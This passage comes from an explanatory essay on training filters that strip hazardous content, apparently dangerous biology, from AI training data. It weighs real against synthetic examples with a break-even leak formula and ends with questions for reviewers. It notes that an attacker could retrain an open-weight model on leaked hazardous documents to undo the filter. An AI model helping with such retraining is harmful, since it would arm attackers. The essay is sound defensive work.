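In the example, the break-even chance of a leak is 1,000 ÷ 50,000, or 2%, so the real documents are worth using if the builder can keep the chance below that. If using them raised recall only from 80% to 82%, it would prevent 200 misses, and the break-even chance would be 0.4%. With a 1% chance of a leak, the builder should then use stand-ins alone.

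Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the formula shows which ones matter. The chance of a leak should include only the risk that the project adds. If an agency already holds the 300 documents and trains the filter on its own computers, the documents could have leaked anyway, and the project may add very little risk. This favours the small secured set, as long as the finished filter does not reveal what the documents contain.

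Assuming that every missed document does the same damage may overstate the benefit of training the filter on real documents. Models seem to learn more from the first few documents on a subject than from later ones. If 1,000 missed documents are enough to teach the whole method, reducing the number from 2,000 to 1,000 prevents much less than half of the harm.

For an open-weight model, the two parts of the formula are also connected, because an attacker could retrain the model on the leaked documents. The damage from a leak then includes the loss of part of the filter's benefit, which lowers the break-even chance. This risk is smaller for a developer that keeps its weights private.

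The number of missed documents is the hardest figure to obtain without real examples. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), a study of classifiers for harmful model outputs, says that harmful examples are scarce and ethically difficult to obtain. It still insists on testing with an independent collection of real harmful content before deployment, because a classifier trained on synthetic data may give a false sense of security. Marshall and colleagues would keep the most dangerous biology out of training data and have models refuse to provide it to anyone except researchers who verify the filtering.

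If a custodian already has to hold some real documents for testing, collecting a few dozen more for training may add little risk, as long as the training and test documents stay separate. A builder with no access to real documents can still use stand-ins, but has no good basis for claiming that the documents the filter misses are a smaller danger than the leaks avoided by using stand-ins.

### Questions for a reviewer

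A project may describe its data as safe because it is synthetic or benign. A reviewer should ask:

- Did anyone assess the collection as a whole, or only the individual documents?
- Which model wrote the examples, how much does it know about the hazard, and who can use it now?
- Has an expert checked any of the examples for accuracy? If so, who can see the results?
- Are the correct details more common in the dataset than the wrong ones?
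- How much accuracy does the filter lose if the builder randomises those details?
- Who reads the documents that the filter removes, and when does the project delete them?
- Will the project publish the filter, and what would someone find by running it on a public web collection?
- If the data leaked, could an attacker use it to retrain the model?
- Has anyone measured the filter's recall on real hazardous documents? If not, how many missed documents is the project assuming when it says that stand-ins are the safer choice?
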